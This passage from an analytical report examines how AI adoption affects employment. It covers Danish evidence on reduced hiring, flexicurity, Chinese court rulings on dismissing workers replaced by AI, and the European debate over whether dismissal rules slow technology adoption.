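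The number of workers with less than two years' service fell about 24% below trend, and the average age of staff rose. Young, university-educated workers were most affected. Larger adopters moved jobs from exposed occupations to others but kept total headcount on trend, which is easier for a firm with many departments than for a small broker.

The fastest-growing small firms expanded at about the same rate with or without AI. The gap between adopters and non-adopters was clearest among firms with middling growth. A plausible explanation is that firms with strong demand hire anyway, while firms with ordinary demand can manage without replacing everyone who leaves.

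Average wages at adopting firms did not change relative to other firms. According to the earlier slides, the method could miss some wage effects. If AI lowered claims clerks' wages across the industry, adopters and non-adopters would both pay less, and the comparison would not detect the drop.

### Why the result may not be the effect of AI

Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the slower growth. Managers may decide to grow with fewer people and buy AI as part of that plan, in which case hiring might have slowed without the software. About half of the adopters also said that AI had not yet been profitable, so some may have held back on hiring because of what they expected AI to do rather than what it had already done.

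Another weakness is that the comparison relies on firms' pre-2023 trends. Many firms hired quickly in 2021 and 2022 after the pandemic, and those that grew unusually fast would probably have slowed down anyway. If adopters were due for a larger slowdown, a gap would open in 2023 and widen steadily, which is what the data show. Adopters and non-users followed their trends almost identically before 2023, but this is only modest reassurance because the researchers fitted the trends to those same years.

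The concentration in exposed occupations makes AI a more likely explanation than a general slowdown. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimated shortfall over two years was about 8% in the June slides and 6% in the September paper. It rose to about 14% when the researchers gave more weight to firms that did not use AI but resembled the adopters.

Monthly pay records also make the estimates more precise. When Bonin and colleagues repeated the analysis with annual company accounts, the possible effects ranged from about −8% to +5%, too wide a range to be useful. This imprecision may help explain why Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, who matched a survey of more than 12,000 European and American firms to company accounts, found that AI raised productivity by 4% without reducing employment.

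### A second Danish study that found no effect

Humlum and Vestergaard reached a different conclusion in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (March 2026), the newest version of a study they first circulated as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect first, including office clerks, customer support staff and software developers. They linked the answers to pay records and compared chatbot users with non-users before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

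By December 2024, chatbot users' earnings and hours had not changed relative to non-users', and the estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2%. Workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots had not changed their total hours, hiring or layoffs relative to other workplaces. People who had worked there before ChatGPT's release had kept their hours, whether they stayed or left. Almost 98% of users said that chatbots had made no difference to their pay.

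The work itself had changed more. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking what the software had written. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, often into IT support or office work, and switchers' earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. It is unclear whether chatbots helped people make these moves or whether people new to an occupation find chatbots more useful.

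Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career employment in Denmark had fallen in several occupations exposed to AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found that in the United States, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to other workers. The Danish fall, however, was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Early-career workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points from about 8%, and adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of that. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the wider economy may be responsible, or that employers froze hiring because they expected AI to change the work.

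Timing explains some of the disagreement, since the central bank's gap almost doubled in the year after Humlum and Vestergaard's data end. But the central bank already found adopters 6% behind after two years, so timing does not explain all of it. The two studies also compare different groups. The central bank compared adopters with firms that reported no AI use, whereas about 40% of workers at Humlum and Vestergaard's least active workplaces had used chatbots at work. If AI was reducing hiring at those workplaces too, comparing them with more active ones would miss part of the effect. The central bank found no gap at larger firms.

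The central bank study is probably the better guide to hiring, because it covers another year and identifies the early users. Humlum and Vestergaard's study is better for people already in exposed jobs. Together, they suggest that a claims clerk with four years' service was fairly safe up to the end of 2024, while someone applying for the same job at a small broker had fewer openings.

### The IMF's estimate of who is at risk

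Both studies measure what has already happened. Renault (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Denmark's Labor Market*, an International Monetary Fund paper, looked at what could happen. For each occupation, he combined how many tasks AI could affect with how far it would help workers instead of replacing them. He concluded that most Danes would benefit from AI but that around a fifth of the workforce, roughly 600,000 people, was at risk of displacement.

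The figure describes which jobs are vulnerable and does not forecast layoffs or their timing. Renault found that women, private-sector employees and people with higher education were more at risk. Men, immigrants and people with little education were less at risk, mainly because their jobs have fewer tasks that AI could do.

The pattern matters for flexicurity because Danish unemployment benefits are capped, so they replace the smallest share of income for well-paid professionals. The system developed around layoffs in factories and on building sites. If Renault is right, many of the next people to need it will be graduates who would receive less than half of their salary in benefits.

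### Krogstrup's case for the Danish model

Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, defended the Danish system in a Bloomberg interview in November 2026. According to ynet's *מפטרת בלי בעיה* (2026), an Israeli news report of the interview, she argued that easy hiring and firing and a culture of changing jobs help firms adapt their staff to AI quickly and use it better, and make it easier for people whose jobs disappear to find new ones. She expected countries with more rigid labour markets to struggle, but said that flexibility had to come with income security.

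Denmark is adopting AI quickly. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms used it, the highest share in the EU, where the average was 20%. Other countries are also adopting it quickly.

| Country | Firms using AI in 2025 | Firms using AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 42% | 59% |
| Finland | 38% | 55% |
| Norway | About 30% | Almost 50% |
| Germany | 26% | 37% |

The Danish figures come from B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026), and the Finnish ones from Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Digi.no's *KI brukes i nesten alle hjem og i fem av ti bedrifter* reports the Norwegian survey, and Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports the German one.

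Finland gained 17 points in a year, the same as Denmark, and Norway gained slightly more, though neither country is known for dismissal as easy as Denmark's. The Nordic countries do share a highly digital economy and an educated workforce. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026), in *Who Adopts AI?*, found that large Danish firms and those with good digital infrastructure were more likely to adopt AI, and that firms with more science and engineering graduates were more likely to adopt its core technologies. Krogstrup mentioned both widespread digitalisation and the flexible labour market when she presented the central bank's analysis in September, according to B.T.'s *Analyse* (2026). Easy dismissal may still help, but the Nordic figures alone provide little evidence that it does. A later section covers the wider European dispute on this point.

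These surveys also count any use of AI, so a broker whose staff draft emails with a chatbot counts the same as an insurer that has automated its claims department. Danish adoption rose from 15% in 2023 to 28% in 2024, but Tænketanken Mandag Morgen's *Minianalyse AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) argues that widespread use is not the same as transformation.

### A shock too small to test the safety net

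The second half of Krogstrup's argument, that the Danish model softens the effects of job loss from AI, is harder to judge because AI has caused little job loss so far. Total employment in Denmark shows no clear effect from AI. Bonin and colleagues found that jobs declined in AI-exposed industries, but they attributed only about a quarter of that pattern to adoption. The rest arose because those industries had more firms that were shrinking anyway.

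Krogstrup infers that the people whom adopters did not hire have found work elsewhere. That is reasonable while total employment holds up, but it can't be checked directly, because nobody can trace the people a firm would otherwise have hired. According to Myllerup (2026), in *Nationalbanken*, she described the findings as a sign that firms were adapting and declined to call them a sign that AI had begun to take jobs.

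Total employment could show little sign of a shortfall at the firms that adopted AI. About 2.4 million people work at Danish firms with ten or more employees. If the small firms that adopted AI in 2023 employ 4% of them, or 96,000 people, a 15% shortfall at those firms would be 14,400 jobs over almost three years, or 0.6% of the total. Ordinary growth at other firms could easily hide that.

The share of firms using AI has since almost quadrupled. If small adopters came to employ four times as many people and reacted in the same way, the shortfall would be 57,600 jobs, more than 60% of the number of people registered as unemployed in May 2026. This is only an illustration, since later adopters may use AI more lightly and some of the missing jobs would reappear at competitors. But the labour market has stayed calm since 2023 in large part because few firms adopted AI early and demand for workers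 was strong, and neither is a feature of flexicurity.

The Danish system may still deserve some credit. Because Danes change jobs often, a firm can shrink a department quickly without dismissing anyone, and those who leave find openings at other firms. Bonin and colleagues suggested in June that AI had spread slowly enough, compared with normal job turnover, for people to get jobs elsewhere. The evidence does not show how benefits, interviews and retraining would perform if thousands of clerks lost their jobs at once, because so far firms have mostly adjusted before anyone needed that help.

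Krogstrup told Bloomberg that the central bank expected no substantial effect on the overall figures before the end of 2028, though "pockets" of unemployment could appear in some groups. The bank has not ruled out lower employment in the longer run. Employers seem more worried. *AI kan koste dig jobbet* (Hartung 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy Ballisager in which almost half of Danish firms expected that AI could lead to job losses within two years. Morten Ballisager, its director, pointed to layoff announcements at the bank Nordea and the IT company Netcompany. The employers' organisation Dansk Industri disagreed, saying that its members had not generally begun to cut jobs and that AI would eventually create more of them.

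### Why less hiring is a problem for both regimes

Strict employment protection does not help a graduate looking for her first job. Notice, severance pay and last-in, first-out rules only protect people who already have jobs, and firing costs may even hurt her chances by making software look cheaper than a new recruit.

The first French evidence shows that hiring of young people has weakened in France as well as in Denmark. Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that since the end of 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in the occupations that AI can most easily do or assist. Contract terminations have also fallen, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively has not differed significantly from that at other firms. France has strict employment protection and Denmark has loose protection, but in both countries existing employees have mostly stayed and fewer new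 ones have joined.

Flexicurity gives new Danish graduates limited protection. They can claim unemployment benefit without having worked if they have completed a vocational or higher education course of at least 18 months and join an insurance fund within two weeks of finishing. They can receive it for one year instead of two, and at lower rates. A graduate under 30 without children would receive about 144,800 kroner before tax over that year, and a parent would receive more.

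The clerk in Copenhagen who earned 40,000 kroner a month before her layoff would receive about as much unemployment benefit in six months as a young graduate gets in the whole year. The graduate needs roughly a year of ordinary pay to earn full benefit rights, so a delay in finding her first job also delays those rights. Someone who leaves general upper secondary school at 19 and looks for office work has no right to unemployment benefit.

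Some remedies for layoffs don't help here either. Firms wouldn't pay Blanchard and Tirole's layoff tax for declining to hire, and the tax could make them more hesitant to recruit. Subsidised first jobs fit better. In the Danish register study by Jespersen, Munch and Skipper, subsidised jobs in private firms covered their own cost, though the study looked at unemployed people in general, not graduates. Krogstrup also thinks that companies, and perhaps governments, need to work out how young people will get their first job.

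### The public sector and public opinion

Until now, workers not hired by private firms that adopted AI could look for jobs elsewhere, including in the public sector. The government that took office in 2026 plans to use AI there too. In its political platform, it promises a "massive" investment in AI to free up the equivalent of at least 30,000 full-time posts, according to Sanganee (2026) in *30.000 årsværk*, a critical commentary in the left-wing newspaper Arbejderen. That is roughly 4% of Denmark's public workforce.

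The government says it will free staff time for other tasks, not dismiss people. Arbejderen objects that the government set its target before showing which systems could meet it, at what price, and whether quality and legal safeguards would be maintained. It also warns that a productivity target could become a target for cutting staff. The easiest way to meet such a target without dismissals would be to leave vacancies unfilled, as the small private firms have done. If public and private employers both did that, the graduates who had been finding jobs elsewhere would have fewer places to look.

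The share of Danes who use generative AI at work rose from just under 24% in October 2023 to just over 56% in December 2025, but trust in it hardly changed. These findings come from a University of Southern Denmark survey reported in *The use of AI is increasing* (Elbrønd, 2026).

In a survey by the Danish foundation TrygFonden, two in three people thought that AI would benefit Danish firms, but only about half as many expected gains for employees, according to B.T.'s *Ekspert er optimistisk trods frygt for AI på arbejdsmarkedet* (2026). Of all respondents, 46% feared that AI would make it harder for young people and new graduates to find work, as did about 60% of those aged 18 to 35.

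Frederik Olsen, an analyst at a think tank with ties to the Danish labour movement, told the news agency Ritzau that there was no sign yet of AI raising unemployment, even in the jobs where he would expect it. He remained optimistic because of the flexible labour market and the Danish model, as long as the country invests in further training. He said the first small effects on young people were already visible.

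## China: court rulings against dismissing workers replaced by AI

Danish firms that adopted AI mostly hired fewer people, but some Chinese firms dismissed workers whose work AI had taken over, and several of those workers sued. Between December 2025 and June 2026, authorities in Beijing, Hangzhou and Guangzhou each published a case that a worker had won. These rulings roughly double the cost of one kind of dismissal, but they do not ban layoffs caused by AI, and employers still have several other ways to cut staff.

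### A pay cut of 40%

A worker whom the courts identified only by his surname, Zhou, joined a technology company in Hangzhou in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor on 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,650), according to *Chinese Court rules firms can't lay off workers because of AI* (Daily FT, 2026). He checked the answers that the company's language models gave to users and filtered out sensitive content. When AI took over that work, the company offered him a lower-level post at 15,000 yuan, which he refused. *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (Pak, 2026) reports that the company ended his contract, citing AI's effect on the role and a reduced need for staff.

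Chinese workers and employers must take a dispute to arbitration before they can go to court. Zhou won in arbitration, so the company sued him in the Yuhang District Court and lost, then lost again on appeal. Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) reports that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court published the case on 28 April 2026. *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal*, from the French AI news site Le Recul, puts the award at 260,000 yuan, or more than ten months' pay.

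### A choice, not a circumstance

The dispute concerned Article 40 of the Labor Contract Law, translated in China Justice Observer's *Labor Contract Law of China* (2012). The article lets an employer dismiss a worker with 30 days' notice, or an extra month's pay, if the objective conditions behind the contract have changed so much that neither side can carry it out. The employer must also have tried and failed to agree new terms with the worker.

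The Hangzhou courts found that Zhou's employer met neither condition. Its circumstances had not changed in the legal sense, because it was not shrinking or in financial trouble and adopting AI was a strategic choice. The post it offered Zhou was not a reasonable offer because the pay cut was so large.

The Beijing case followed similar reasoning. A man who had collected map data by hand since July 2009 lost his job in late 2024, after his employer switched to automated collection and closed his department. Taylor Wessing (2026), an international law firm, explains that Beijing's guidelines limit a "significant change" to unforeseeable events outside an employer's normal business risks. Caixin gives natural disasters as an example. Adopting AI was a business decision, so the employer could not pass the risk to the worker. The employer also failed to prove that it had discussed a new contract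 with him. He won at arbitration and in two courts.

A third ruling, from Guangzhou, concerned a graphic designer named Wei, whose employer dismissed him after three years, arguing that AI could do his work. In 千龙网's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026), a Chinese news report, Judge Chen Shiyuan says there is no blanket answer on whether such dismissals are lawful. Courts have to ask whether AI's takeover of the particular job was irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. They should also ask whether the job has gone for good and whether training or a transfer could keep the worker employed. Wei's employer had created a new type of design post while abolishing his, so it still needed designers.

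An employer could in theory pass this test, but passing it may get harder with time. The last insurer to automate its claims department could plausibly argue that competition had left it no choice, which would help it show that the change was irresistible, but it could hardly claim that it had not foreseen the change.

### The price of getting it wrong

The law sets the payments by formula:

severance = 1 month's pay × years of service

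compensation for unlawful dismissal = 2 × severance

The second line matches the scale in Italy's 2015 Jobs Act but lacks that law's general limit of 24 months' pay. China caps the sums only for people who earn more than three times the local average. The Beijing map worker, who had more than 15 years' service, would be due roughly 31 months' pay.

Zhou's award of 260,000 yuan looks high by this formula. He had at most a little over three years' service, which gives no more than 175,000 yuan at 25,000 a month, so the award may include other pay he was owed. Wei's employer had already paid him 41,000 yuan, which covered severance and a month's pay in place of notice, and the courts ordered another 35,000, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026).

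Such sums may not deter a firm that expects software to replace someone permanently. If AI did all of Zhou's work, his employer would recover the 260,000 yuan in under 11 months from the salary it no longer paid him, not counting the cost of the software. The rule is a stronger deterrent when the saving is small or uncertain. Moving him to the lower-paid post would have saved only 10,000 yuan a month, and the award equals 26 months of that saving.

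The table shows what an insurance clerk with four years' service and pay equivalent to €3,000 a month would get under Chinese law.

| How her job ends | Payment | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful dismissal | €24,000 | She can ask for her job back instead, if the work still exists |
| Mass layoff after a major technological change | €12,000 | The firm warns the union or staff 30 days ahead and files a plan with the labour authorities |
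| Agreement that the employer proposes | €12,000 | She consents |
| Fixed-term contract that the employer lets lapse | €12,000 | She has not yet gained the right to an open-ended contract |
| Resignation | Nothing | She gives 30 days' notice |

The biggest gap in the rule is Article 41, which lets a company dismiss at least 20 people, or at least a tenth of its staff, after "a major technological updating" if it still has too many workers after trying to change their contracts. A firm therefore risks paying double severance if it replaces one clerk with software, but may owe only the ordinary amount if it replaces its whole claims department. The employer in the Beijing case had abolished an entire department but relied on Article 40. Taylor Wessing advises companies that need to cut jobs to use Article 41 or a mutual agreement instead.

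Firms can also avoid the limits on dismissal by letting fixed-term contracts expire, but not indefinitely, because a worker who renews after two in a row normally has the right to an open-ended contract. The law does not help people whom firms never hire.

Pressure to resign is the hardest to police. An employer cannot cut a worker's pay without her written agreement, but she may agree because she fears losing the job. Agreeing also reduces any later severance, which is based on her average pay over the last 12 months. After a year in the lower-paid post, Zhou's severance would have fallen from 25,000 yuan to 15,000 yuan for each year of service.

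### Enforcement, and what firms have done since

Chinese dismissal law is strict on paper. Guang Li, a specialist in Chinese employment law at Taylor Wessing's Munich office, told Michigan Public that it is to some extent more protective than German law. But Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, said in the same report that the state lacks both the capacity and the interest to enforce its laws rigorously.

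The published cases don't show how often workers win, because officials chose them as examples. The Hangzhou ruling is a model for other courts, and Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, says in The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) that people are now far more willing to sue. That is plausible, but she has an interest in saying so. Zhou had to go through an arbitration and two court cases to win. He is 35, which many Chinese technology companies consider too old, so the difficulty of finding another job may matter more to him than the money.

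*China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs in AI adoption*, a Reuters report published by The Daily Herald, draws on interviews with nine workers about how firms have adapted. They described small rounds of layoffs meant to avoid the government's attention. One large internet company began dropping contractors in March 2026 and then cut graduate recruitment. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud division expected gradual cuts and unfilled vacancies instead of one mass layoff. A senior manager at a financial technology company said that private firms would have to tolerate some inefficiency because mass layoffs could have political consequences.

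That last remark suggests that political pressure matters at least as much as the courts. Reuters describes cuts of more than 10% of staff as needing government approval. The law requires a company only to explain the cuts and submit its plan, but a firm that has to show officials its planned layoffs may well treat this as asking for permission.

Some companies also rank employees by how much they use AI and count the ranking in performance reviews. This could give employers another way to dismiss workers, because Article 40 lets them dismiss someone who remains incompetent after training or a transfer. A clerk who was slow to adopt the software might then lose her job for poor performance, without the firm having to mention automation.

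Large layoffs have continued. *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (Chan and Fu, 2026) describes a Beijing programmer who lost his job along with about 160 colleagues, two weeks after his boss asked him that question. Chinese technology giants have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI. Many of these cuts may be lawful, through Article 41 or negotiated departures. The evidence on firms' responses consists of interviews and individual cases. It is consistent with the gaps in the law, but it cannot show how many dismissals the rulings prevented.

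### France, Germany and Spain

In France, Germany and Spain, by contrast, new technology can be a valid reason for dismissal, and the law protects workers mostly through the steps an employer must take first.

The French Labour Code explicitly lists technological change among the grounds for economic dismissal. Soulier Avocats' *Le droit du travail face aux enjeux de l'intelligence artificielle*, a law firm's commentary, notes that even a company in perfect financial health could use this ground. France's highest civil court had already accepted that a firm may reorganise to prevent difficulties that technological change would cause later, in a ruling reproduced in the Université de Montpellier's teaching materials. According to a parliamentary inquiry by the Assemblée nationale, judges defined the concept case by case until a 2016 law spelled it out.

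In France, Zhou's refusal would have counted against him, because economic dismissal there includes cases where a worker refuses a change to an essential part of the contract, such as pay, that results from new technology. But his employer would first have had to make every effort to train and adapt him, and to look for a suitable vacancy elsewhere in the company or its group within France. FGTA-FO's *Veille juridique du 12 au 26 fevrier 2026* (2026), a union's legal bulletin, quotes the rule. French works councils can also demand to be consulted before a company introduces AI. According to CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA*, judges have tended to support them on consultation but less consistently on the right to appoint an expert.

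German courts generally accept a company's decision to reorganise unless it is plainly unreasonable or arbitrary, but they look more closely at the consequences. The employer has to show that the clerk's work has really disappeared and that it has no other suitable post for her, including one she could do after reasonable retraining. If it keeps some clerks and dismisses others, it must weigh their length of service, age, dependants and any severe disability.

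Spain allows dismissal for "technical" causes, meaning changes in the tools or methods of production, but judges can still find that the cause is only a pretext for saving money. In 2019 a labour court in Las Palmas ruled that the dismissal of an office worker replaced by a software robot was unfair, with reasoning close to that of the Chinese rulings. The decision does not bind other courts because it came from a first-level court. The Spanish commentator Fierro Rodríguez (2026), in *Una sentencia china no exportable sobre despido e inteligencia artificial*, considers that the Hangzhou ruling cannot be exported.

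| Country | Is replacement by software a valid ground? | Minimum severance for the clerk if the dismissal is lawful | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Generally not for one person, possibly for a mass layoff | €12,000 | €24,000 or her job back |
| France | Yes, after attempts at training and redeployment | €3,000 | A further €9,000 to €15,000 at firms with 11 or more staff |
| Germany | Usually, if the work has gone and no other post is available | None by general law | Her job back in principle, often a settlement |
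| Spain | Yes, if the cause is genuine | €7,890 | €13,020 |

These countries differ less in practice than in law. An employer that offers a clerk proper retraining and a comparable post would probably satisfy the courts in any of them, while an employer that offers her only a 40% pay cut would risk losing in most.

Other governments have so far been more willing to count AI layoffs than to restrict them. Since 2025, New York State has asked companies filing mass layoff notices whether automation was a cause. A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would make large companies report AI-related job cuts to the federal government. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) reports that calls for clearer law are growing in China as such cases multiply. The State Council, China's cabinet, said in May that it was working on "comprehensive legislation".

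### Whether it is a good rule

Lu Jingbo, a lawyer who advises China's official trade union federation, told the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) that if companies take all the gains from new technology while workers bear the costs, the balance that labour law is meant to maintain breaks down. The economic case for Blanchard and Tirole's layoff tax is similar.

The rule may be most useful before a dispute reaches court. An employer that risks paying double severance has a reason to offer a decent alternative post, and a worker who prefers to leave can ask for more than the basic amount. The Hangzhou ruling encouraged firms to train people for more skilled work before moving them to other jobs at the same level.

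However, the distinction between choice and circumstance is a poor guide to which dismissals are harmful. A loss-making insurer can dismiss clerks because it is in difficulty, while a profitable one that automates the same work cannot. The best defence of the distinction is that the profitable insurer is better able to redeploy its clerks. The rule also gives firms an incentive to blame falling sales for layoffs that software caused, which makes it harder to tell how many jobs AI is replacing.

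Making dismissal more expensive harms young people in a way that the court cases do not show, because it makes hiring riskier, as in the earlier example of the insurer's firing costs. Citibank estimates that 9.6% of Chinese jobs are at high risk from AI, compared with 13.6% for workers in their twenties. About one in six people aged 16 to 24 was already unemployed in June 2026.

Friedman thinks the government's position is inconsistent, because it wants to dominate AI industries but objects when companies use the technology to replace workers. The government's "AI Plus" programme aims for 70% adoption across key sectors by 2027. If that happens, many people would lose jobs in ways that Article 40 does not cover, and China would need to support them better. Liu Qingfeng, a technology company founder and National People's Congress deputy, has proposed a state insurance scheme for people who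 lose their jobs to AI. That would bring China closer to flexicurity, but for now the government is mainly urging companies to hold off on layoffs.

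## Europe's dispute over whether dismissal rules slow AI adoption

Chinese courts have made it more expensive to replace a worker with AI, while the dispute in Europe is over whether dismissal already costs so much that firms hold back from new technology. In *Time for a Regulatory Reset?*, a chapter of its December 2025 *Economic Outlook*, the OECD argued that strict dismissal rules can make firms hesitate to try technologies with very uncertain results, such as AI. It called continental Europe's stricter rules "a potential key reason" for its lag behind the United States in high technology. The union body TUAC rejected the claim the same day.

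The dispute mixes the development of AI with its use. A few technology companies develop AI, and they put expensive engineers on projects that often fail. Any insurer with a claims department can use it. Strict dismissal rules could hold back development without doing much to slow adoption.

### Why failure costs more under strict rules

Suppose a technology company starts five AI projects, each with 100 engineers earning €100,000 a year. One succeeds and brings in €100 million. The other four fail, and each loses €15 million before the company lays anyone off. The company is €40 million ahead, but it has 400 engineers with nothing to do.

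If laying off an engineer costs seven months' pay, the four failures cost another €23 million and the company still makes €17 million. If it costs 31 months' pay, the failures cost €103 million and the company loses €63 million. A company that expected that loss would not start the projects.

Now suppose the company makes small improvements to an established product. Four of the five projects succeed and earn €15 million each, and one fails and loses €15 million. After paying for layoffs, the company makes €39 million where dismissal costs are lower and €19 million where they are higher, so the projects are worth doing in either country. High dismissal costs therefore push companies towards safe projects. A large company could reduce this effect by moving some engineers to the project that succeeded.

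Silicon Continent, a newsletter on European growth, applies the same logic to venture capital funds, which finance start-ups. It reports a calculation that Europe's restructuring costs should lower the funds' annual return by about four percentage points. Between 1998 and 2018, European funds returned about five points a year less than American ones. The match is suggestive, but if dismissal costs explained four of those five points, only about one would be left for all the other differences between the two continents.

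### What the estimates of restructuring costs measure

The OECD based its claim about Europe's lag on Coatanlem and Coste's *Cost of Failure and Competitiveness in Disruptive Innovation* (2024), a policy brief that estimated that restructuring costs about ten times more in countries with strong protection than in countries with weak protection. Yann Coatanlem belongs to the think tank Club Praxis, and Oliver Coste to a foundation that studies disruptive innovation. The German bank KfW cites their larger study, *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity* (2025), which compares 250 restructuring plans.

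The estimates come from dividing what a company reported spending on a restructuring plan by the number of jobs it cut, and then by its average salary. They include only plans with credible figures. For example, the German chipmaker Infineon set aside €140 million in 2024 to cut 500 jobs in Germany. That is €280,000 per job, or about 50 months of its average pay of €67,000 a year.

| Country | Plans counted | Average cost per job cut, in months of pay | Technology and biotech R&D, share of GDP |
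|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 12 | 63 | 0.1% |
| Italy | 16 | 52 | 0.1% |
| France | 15 | 38 | 0.4% |
| Germany | 18 | 31 | 0.6% |
| United Kingdom | 13 | 18 | 0.6% |
| Sweden | 16 | 10 | 1.2% |
| United States | 22 | 7 | 1.6% |
| Denmark | 10 | 3.3 | 2.9% |
| Switzerland | A handful | 2.5 | 1.8% |

Restructuring also takes longer in Germany. Companies there expected their larger restructuring plans to take 4.3 years on average, whereas Microsoft announced 10,000 layoffs in January 2023 and completed them by the end of March.

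The gap between countries is too large for the method of measurement to explain, but most of the money spent in the costliest cases is beyond what dismissal law requires. Courts can award at most 24 months' pay for an unfair dismissal in Spain and 36 in Italy, yet the average costs are 63 and 52 months' pay. The telecoms company Telefónica raised the Spanish average considerably by spending 108 months' pay per person on what was in effect an early retirement scheme for long-serving staff aged 55 or over. Smaller Spanish companies spent between two and eight months' pay per person on job cuts.

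Coatanlem and Coste reply that they mean employment protection in a broad sense, including works councils and the bargaining that the law makes necessary. This definition is reasonable, since a union that can delay a layoff for years can demand a lot for agreeing to it. But it also means that changing the statute might not change the cost of restructuring. Sweden's dismissal law is stricter than Denmark's, yet restructuring in Sweden is still cheap.

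The Danish average is probably too low because the study included plans for which several companies, among them Novo Nordisk in 2016 and 2018, reported no restructuring costs.

Coatanlem and Coste found a very close correlation between restructuring costs and R&D in technology and biotech, and estimated that cheaper restructuring could add €300 billion a year to the EU's R&D. Their evidence comes from a handful of countries, and the Danish figure depends heavily on Novo Nordisk. Restructuring costs in Britain are little more than half those in Germany, yet the two countries have the same R&D intensity. Coatanlem and Coste also cite the growth of private R&D in Denmark after its flexicurity reform, but the 1990s reforms changed benefits and activation policy, not the dismissal rules.

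The study's funding is linked to Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization. He is a donor to Coste's foundation and, as Science Business reported, cited the findings at a business summit in November 2025. Coatanlem and Coste acknowledge the limits of public accounts and want a proper survey of firms. The European Commission has promised its own study.

### Exempting high earners

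They propose flexicurity for roughly the top 10% of earners, which in Germany means anyone paid more than €6,079 a month. Courts and officials could no longer refuse or delay a company's plans to dismiss these people, and their severance pay would fall. Everyone else would keep their current protection. Germany has done something similar since 2019 for highly paid risk-takers at large banks, whose employers can ask a court to end the contract without giving a reason.

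The proposal is politically clever, because it would not affect nine workers in ten. It also fits the problem of developing AI, since it would cover all the engineers in the example above. But it would do little for adoption, because the insurance clerk on €3,000 a month would cost as much to replace as before.

The security half of flexicurity is weaker than Coatanlem and Coste think. They describe Danish unemployment benefit as 90% of salary up to roughly €21,000 a month, but the ceiling was about 21,000 kroner, or €2,800. Under Danish rules, a German engineer who lost a job paying €8,000 a month would get little more than a third of her pay after the first three months. They may be right that such people find work quickly, but the evidence for that comes from years when technology companies were competing for engineers.

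### Aghion's case for a Danish system in France

Philippe Aghion, a French economist, wants France to go further. He shared the 2025 Nobel prize for work on growth through creative destruction, the process by which new firms and products drive out old ones. In *The Power of Creative Destruction* (2021), written with Céline Antonin and Simon Bunel, he argues that a country should let this happen and protect workers rather than their jobs, with Denmark as his model.

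Part of his case concerns health. Job loss has accompanied despair and early death in parts of the United States, but the book cites Danish research by Alexandra Roulet that found no significant decline in health among people who lost their jobs when a plant closed. Studies of Sweden and Norway, however, found higher death rates among displaced workers.

Many French labour rules start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees, including the duty to set up a plan to limit job losses in a large layoff. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that firms just below the threshold innovated less than expected, apparently because they did not want to cross it, and estimated that the rules reduced innovation in France by about 5%. But the rules cover much more than dismissal, and they held back minor innovations more than radical ones, the opposite of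 what the cost-of-failure argument predicts.

French workers might gain less from the change than Aghion suggests. In the seven-country study, French workers lost little more than Danish ones after a mass layoff, and such layoffs were much rarer in France. Workers on temporary contracts and young people looking for a first permanent job have the most to gain. For everyone else, the case for looser rules depends on whether they would make the whole economy grow faster.

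### The European Commission's model

*Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (Canton 2026), a paper for the European Commission's research department, is the most direct work on AI. In its model, firms differ in productivity, and each can adopt a new technology that makes it more productive but must then pay to reorganise its staff. Stricter dismissal rules raise that cost, so a firm must already be more productive for adoption to be profitable.

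That would normally mean that only the best firms adopt. But Canton also considers restructuring costs that rise with firm size, which changes the result. As a simplified example, suppose AI is worth €2,000 a year per employee to an insurer and costs €100,000 a year to run. Reorganising costs more per head in a bigger company, where staff have served longer and collective rules apply.

| Staff | Value of AI | Restructuring cost, strict rules | Net gain, strict rules | Net gain if restructuring costs a tenth as much |
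|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | €80,000 | €4,000 | −€24,000 | −€20,400 |
| 500 | €1 million | €250,000 | €650,000 | €875,000 |
| 5,000 | €10 million | €10.5 million | −€600,000 | €8.85 million |

The small insurer does not adopt under either set of rules because it cannot cover the running cost. The medium-sized one adopts under both. Only the largest insurer's decision depends on the rules, and in models of this kind the largest firms are usually the most productive. Among the firms that adopt, some add staff and others shrink.

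Canton then considers the invention of new technology. If large firms do not buy it, inventors earn less and have less reason to develop the next version. New firms can partly make up for this, because they have no existing staff to reorganise.

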